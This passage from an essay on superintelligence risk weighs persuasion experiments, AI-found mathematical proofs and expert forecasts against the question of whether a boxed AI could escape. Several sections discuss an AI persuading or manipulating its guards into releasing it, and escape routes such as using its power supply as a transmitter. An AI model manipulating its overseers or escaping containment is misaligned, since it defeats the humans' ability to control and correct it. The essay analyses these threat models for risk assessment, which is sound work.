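| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they could also see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching made no clear difference, with an estimated gain of one point and a margin of error of 1.5. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the AI's average effect of 13.9 points, and the best reached 9.9.

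In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, these canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Machines can therefore out-argue skilled people, at least in text conversations between strangers, and the machines that did so were far short of a superintelligence.

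### Many claims or a hidden lever

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the experiment in which the AI had to wait about as long as a debater and keep its messages about as short. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

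They think the AI usually wins because it fits more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and only 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, and people could hardly tell when a persuader made false ones.

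A believer can say that superhuman persuasion now exists, and that it is unfair to slow the AI to a human pace and then call the result a tie, because speed is one of the advantages Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine to have. A doubter can answer that the AI won arguments by piling up facts, which people have always tried to do, and was just faster at it. Nothing in the results suggests that some special sentence could bypass a person's judgment.

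The doubter's reading seems more relevant to unknown capabilities, because the AI's persuasiveness has a fairly good explanation. But the experiments were a poor way to look for an unknown method of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed the AI to persuade people about policy by giving them information, because earlier research had found that this works best. An AI that follows such instructions will look like a very fast debater whether or not some stranger method exists.

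There is some evidence about other familiar methods of persuasion. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI outperformed them by six points.

Slowing an AI down, as in the experiments, could also serve as a precaution. People who have to talk to an AI they are guarding could limit it to a fifty-word message every minute and a half, which would remove the one advantage that the experiments identified. This might not be enough against a superintelligence, which could perhaps choose those words far better than today's models do.

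### Changing an opinion and breaking a resolution

Unlike gatekeepers in the AI-box game, the participants in these experiments had not decided beforehand to refuse, and none could lose more than £1 by giving in.

Disagreement alone offered little protection against persuasion. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But people can disagree with a position without being determined to keep disagreeing. The experiments measured how easily opinions change when people are willing to change them, so they didn't test the doubter's claim that "I can always just say no."

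Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, about five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 to divide, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

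This fading is more reassuring about elections than about the box, because a voter has to stay persuaded until polling day, while a guard persuaded for only a minute could open the door in that time. A real guard might also face many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects would add up. But the participants in their study had volunteered to chat with strangers, and the builders can choose warier guards.

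So the experiments should raise a doubter's estimate of how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but they can't establish how often a determined guard would give in. They also remove one argument doubters used to make, that computers are clumsy with people.

### Methods that experts thought could not exist

Mathematics provided a test of whether an AI can find what experts have missed. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model and later withdrew three. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, and it had solved 90 of the problems on a list of the top 500 open problems. Unlike the collected anecdotes about evolving programs, this release comes with a rough number of attempts, and the model succeeded on somewhat under a fifth of them.

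One of the results concerned multiplying two very long whole numbers. The method children learn takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits. Mathematicians had brought this down to about n log n, where log n is roughly the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. OpenAI's model improved on n log n very slightly, which most mathematicians had believed nobody could do. Mowshowitz quotes a summary that describes this as probably the most shocking result in the release, since very few people would have predicted it.

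The model also found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. Many people had assumed that n log n was the best possible for this problem too.

Nobody had proved either assumption. People believed them mainly because clever researchers had looked for something better for decades without finding it. A doubter reasons in much the same way when she says that the builders searched for a way out of the box and found none. Believers can fairly cite this as a precedent, and it is a better one than the 10th-century householder because the people who turned out to be wrong were living experts who understood the subject and had stated their opinion in advance.

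The improvements were tiny, though, and have no practical use yet. In November OpenAI also proved that, in the standard model of such computations, any method for the Fourier transform needs at least about n times the square root of log n operations. For a signal with a billion data points, log n is about 30 and its square root is about 5.5, so even a perfect method would be only about five times as fast as the familiar one, ignoring constant factors. The experts were right that nobody could improve much on n log n, although they were wrong to rule out any improvement.

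Experts made the opposite mistake about matrices, which are grids of numbers, by underestimating how fast they could be multiplied. The textbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, and people thought for centuries that it was the fastest way, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, but eventually realised that seven are enough. Later researchers lowered the exponent in n³ to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2, the lowest possible value because the answer has n² entries.

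OpenAI's October release brought the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November the company published a proof, also by an AI, that the exponent can't go any lower. People who expected cleverer methods to reach 2 had extended a trend past the point where it stops. Believers in superintelligence do the same if they argue that growing intelligence will lead to unlimited powers.

The results came so quickly that people hardly had time to form settled opinions about them. On 25 October 2026, a post on the blog Computational Complexity discussed when it is plausible that a known method is the best possible. By 29 November, the post needed an update.

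### A limit that applies to everyone

The November proof shows that any circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, that is at least 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method. A superintelligence would also need at least 500 million, regardless of how much it knew or how long it thought.

Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof works by contradiction. It starts with a network that sorts a list and checks whether anything appears twice. Anyone who could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4 could use the method to compress many such networks into one that is smaller than the task allows. The prospect of anyone proving a limit above 2 surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more than the figure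 of 2.25 did.

This is the best example so far of what doubters mean when they say that some limits apply to every mind. It also shows how much such a limit leaves open. A trillion is 2,000 times 500 million, so nobody could have worked out how far the textbook method was from the limit just by knowing that a limit existed. For four-by-four grids of complex numbers, the formula gives a minimum of only 12 multiplications, while the best known method uses 48.

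The limit also applies only to the task as the proof defines it. The circuit has to treat the entries as unknowns, use the four operations of arithmetic, and give an exact answer. Someone who accepts an approximate answer, or knows that most entries are zero, may need far fewer steps. A proof that a box is secure would have the same weakness, because the machine could escape by doing something the proof's definition of the box left out.

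OpenAI had apparently overlooked another result in its own paper. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), outside researchers noticed the proof also shows that checking a list for repeats with the simple logic gates found in computer chips takes a number of steps that must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of this type for decades, and one of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, described the subject as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s.

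Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thinks the overlooked result may matter more than the one about matrices, because it could help with the much larger question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is no, as most experts believe, some puzzles would stay hard for any intelligence. Zamir said that if the chance of somebody settling the question had been 1% the day before, it might now be 5%. Experts rarely say publicly how much a result changed their estimates, and his change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about five under Bayes' rule.

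### Surprising, but recognisable

The fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can solve the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found by working with the company's model, Claude. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how people on the internet quickly checked the proof and then drastically shortened it. The claim that an AI would manage this had seemed like part of a story and is now settled, but the fictional AI's microscopic factories remain untested.

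Believers might see these proofs as a first example of strong uncontainability, since hardly anyone foresaw them and many are very hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, and she did little but study OpenAI's proof of it for several weeks before she explained it to colleagues.

But observers wouldn't recognise a strongly uncontainable agent's best plan even if they saw it. Mathematicians can recognise a correct proof without understanding it, because the computer program Lean can check every step against rules written in advance. The proofs resemble Deep Blue's winning moves in this respect. They are good evidence that an AI can find things in a known space of possibilities that experts had searched and given up on, but not that it can find something outside that space.

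No tool can check escape plans the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. If a machine described a way to use its power supply as a transmitter, engineers would have to build it to be sure that it worked, and people trying to contain the machine would not want to do that.

### Who changed their minds

A reporter for Quanta Magazine began reporting an article about AI and mathematics in the autumn of 2025, expecting AI's effect on the field to be limited. AI models had seemed unreliable to the reporter, who was familiar with technology companies' promises after 25 years in journalism. The reporter's opinion changed over months of reporting, well before the results of October and November.

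The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes a larger change. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include the growing share of AI companies' research that AI already does and the speed of progress in mathematics, which he calls really important. He says that in 2023 people complained that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

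The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped develop the argument about flawed safety calculations, points out that current AI systems are good at proving things but have shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. He adds that new questions matter less in AI research than in mathematics, since AI companies mostly want whatever makes a model score better, and a machine that tries thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that work would suit them very well.

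That argument needs to be specific, because Patel had once considered a simpler one that failed. About three years before the interview *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, he asked Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson answered, correctly, that it would be one more benchmark. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that the latest models can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

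Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, because a model can improve its score without getting better at what people want. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. If Wu is right, success in mathematics is a poor guide to success in AI research, since a proof is either correct or not and nobody has to invent a score for it.

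Ege Erdil had seen the same results and changed his view less. He co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with two others and now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side and has written well-known scenarios of rapid AI progress, puts that chance above 50%.

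They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI research without needing more computers, the improved AIs improve it further, and ten years of progress take perhaps six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this. Mathematics provides little of the evidence he wants, because proving a theorem doesn't require training a series of large models to find out whether an idea works. The result answered one of Patel's doubts but not the one that matters most to Erdil, so it could change Patel's view a lot and Erdil's hardly at all without either of them ignoring it.

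Their disagreement is also fairly small. Measured in odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, while the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant differed by a factor of about 200 at the end of the eight-week study. If no such AI exists by the start of 2029, that will favour Erdil's estimate over an estimate of 50% by 1.6 to 1. If one does, it will favour the higher estimate by 2.5 to 1. Neither result would be decisive, but Erdil has also made predictions that can be checked sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

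### What a proof can't tell anyone about physics

AI has solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which disproves the claim that it never would. This doesn't disprove the claim that a machine can't discover new physics by thinking, because mathematicians can check a proof without observing the world. The physicist Matt Strassler makes this point in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026). He regards the recent advances as historic and thinks AI will soon do most of the work in theoretical physics. But he says that if an AI invented seven new theories of quantum gravity, only experiments could show which of them describes our universe.

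Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who tried to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity from a model and failed, even after it processed 400 million tokens, or fragments of text. This is only an anecdote, and a later model might succeed. Even then, physicists would still need to test the theory.

How far the mathematical results should move the doubter therefore depends on what she doubts. A machine could find an overlooked use of the *known* laws largely by deduction, which AI is already good at. Strassler describes a Harvard colleague who used Claude to solve whole new classes of integrals that matter in particle physics, then found the same integrals in other sciences and has now applied the method in dozens of projects. A doubter who gave a 1% chance to an escape through some overlooked effect of ordinary electronics would move to about 5% if she responded as strongly as Zamir did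 to the news about circuits.

She has no similar reason to raise her estimate for an escape through *undiscovered* laws. Carroll's case against a usable new force rests on measurements, which haven't changed since before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. Theorems about prime numbers aren't evidence that a better theorist could learn more from those measurements, though believers expect this and may be right.

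One of Patel's suggested measures of progress, which would be testable, is how quickly an AI could work out general relativity if it had seen only material from before 1700. This would be a much fairer test than three frames of a falling apple, since the AI would have Newton's theory and all the astronomy of the time. Its material would not include the oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers discovered in the 19th century. The AI might well write down Einstein's equations, but it would have little reason to prefer them to Newton's.
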